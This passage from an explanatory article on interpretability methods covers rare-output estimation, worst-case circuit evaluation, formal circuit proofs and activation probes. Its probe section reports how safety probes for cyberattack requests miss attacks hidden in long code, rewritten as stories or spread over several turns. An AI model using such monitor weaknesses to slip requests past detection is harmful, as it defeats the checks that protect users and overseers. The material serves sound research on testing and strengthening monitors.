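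A successful search for such inputs doesn't show how often they occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small transformer would choose a particular token. They searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected for how much the search had favoured those inputs. This gave better estimates than plain sampling or extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the model's logits.

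However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, such searches often find no suitable input and estimate zero. An alternative splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 10,000 activations into 100 million. This avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats the parts as independent. Redrawing components independently, discussed earlier, has the same problem.

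Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the rare event's probability in stages. A probability of one in a million, for instance, is the product of six conditional probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. At each stage, their method discards the activations furthest from the event, copies the others and moves the copies slightly. It was less biased than recombination in two of three small transformers and about equally biased in the third. Its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations. Recombination could still be the better choice where an underestimate would do much more harm than a false alarm.

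### Worst-case scores

Ranking by the largest effect instead of the average would put component A above component B if the corpus contained even one of A's inputs. The same change is useful for whole circuits, since identifying a circuit implies that everything outside it is unimportant for the task.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits on a million pairs each, made by combining 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 donors. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. A value of 0 means identical predictions.

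| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing a function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst prompts for indirect object identification often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit are dormant on most prompts but become active in romantic contexts. The task used only eight objects, so other objects might produce failures too.

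Some of the divergence comes from the donors. For the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one donor, which pushed the circuit towards a word from that donor. For the greater-than task, the worst pairs combined a late year, which few completions can follow, with a donor that allowed almost any completion. The average divergences were also high, perhaps partly because the test allowed the donor to differ from the clean prompt in more ways than the original datasets did.

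The worst case found in a sample may not be the true worst case, but it can give an upper bound on a percentile. With 299 independent inputs, there is a 95% chance that the largest observed value is at or above the true 99th percentile. This bound is loose because it uses the largest value. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that using the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound instead takes 1,049 inputs. A tight bound on the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 inputs and still doesn't cover the worst 1 in 1,000 inputs.

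A search for the worst case can also cover ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) divides the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into many small parts. For each input, the training method estimates which parts are necessary, then looks for the combination of partial ablations of the other parts that does the most damage. Training on these combinations favours a division in which the unnecessary parts can be removed together. Testing one component at a time can't establish this. The inputs still come from a corpus, so a part that looks unnecessary on all of them may be needed on others.

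### Proofs over a region of inputs

A proof is the only test in the table that can establish that components don't matter on a set of inputs too large to check one by one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) obtains such proofs for small image classifiers. The method joins the full network to a copy in which the components outside the circuit are fixed at zero, so that both receive the same image. A verification program then bounds the difference between the two outputs over every image within a small distance of the given ones. If the difference can't exceed a chosen tolerance, the excluded components are unnecessary throughout that region.

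The search starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a version of the search that replaces the proof with ordinary tests on sampled images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
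| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, by construction. They had only about one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits may often have failed because they lacked very few components. These failures occurred close to the images used to find the circuits, before any change of domain.

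Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works when the excluded components are replaced with any set of values they could have for inputs in a region. Of the circuits found with mean ablation, 33% to 63% passed this stricter test. The proofs took up to 90 minutes per circuit on average, depending on the dataset.

A proof for photographs of crocodiles on land would still not cover crocodiles in water, because the proven regions contain only slight changes to each pixel. Text is even harder, because replacing one word moves an embedding a long way and most of the vectors in between correspond to no word. A region large enough to include the new sentence would therefore also include many inputs that can't occur. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

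### Activation probes on production traffic

There is more deployment evidence for activation probes than for component rankings. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and, despite the name, is unrelated to the probe corpus. Companies use activation probes to detect harmful requests because the probes add very little computation. Their results in deployment show whether a pattern found in activations on one set of inputs remains usable on another, but not whether the model relies on that pattern.

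In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested the probe on prompts where large amounts of code surrounded the request. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
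|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The linear probe probably failed because it averages over all the tokens in a prompt. A request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 9,000 to that average. The activations must still have distinguished attacks from ordinary code, because the probe in the fourth row fixed most of the problem without training on any long prompts. Averaging hides a few important tokens in the same way that a pooled importance score hides a few important inputs. Taking the maximum score can instead cause false alarms, as the last row shows, because a longer prompt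 has more chances to produce one.

Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Neither remedy covered every shift. The probe in the fourth row still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Methods that don't read activations can have these problems too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 55% of the long attacks.

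A probe can also keep most of its ability to rank prompts while its threshold stops working. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in two models derived from it. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The study recommends resetting the threshold on the product's own data and measuring false alarms there.

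Coverage of the deployment data seems to matter more than the amount of training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train these probes on synthetic text. In its experiments, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) by only a few hundredths for probes for harmful or high-stakes requests, but by up to 0.21 for probes for instructions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) links unreliable transfer from curated prompts to real conversations with the distance between those conversations and the examples used to build the monitor.

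### The probe corpus as an experimental control

Researchers who build narrow corpora can reply that the narrowness is deliberate. If two prompts differ only in a name, any change in the output must come from the name. On ordinary web text, a head that handles names also responds to grammar, topic and formatting, and sentences that require the behaviour may be too rare to study. These researchers can use a narrow corpus to isolate a behaviour without claiming that all deployment inputs resemble that corpus.

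This reply is sound when the claim is about how the model performs the behaviour under the stated conditions. It can also support a wider claim if the features the corpus holds fixed don't interact with the component. Researchers can check this by changing those features one at a time. For ten features with two settings each, this takes 11 corpora, including the original. Testing every combination would take 1,024, so researchers usually have to assume that the more complicated interactions are small. Bayat Makou and colleagues made one such check by varying word frequency, and found that the circuits mostly transferred.

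A low score doesn't justify ignoring a component, because using matched prompt pairs as a control can hide its role. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that activation patching misses any component whose activation varies from one prompt pair to another but is the same for both prompts in a pair. Suppose some pairs are in English and others in Italian, and the prompts in each pair differ only in the landmark. A head that encodes the language has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing and it scores exactly zero, even though the model may need it to answer in the right language. Mean ablation over the whole corpus would detect this head, and the study found that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits.
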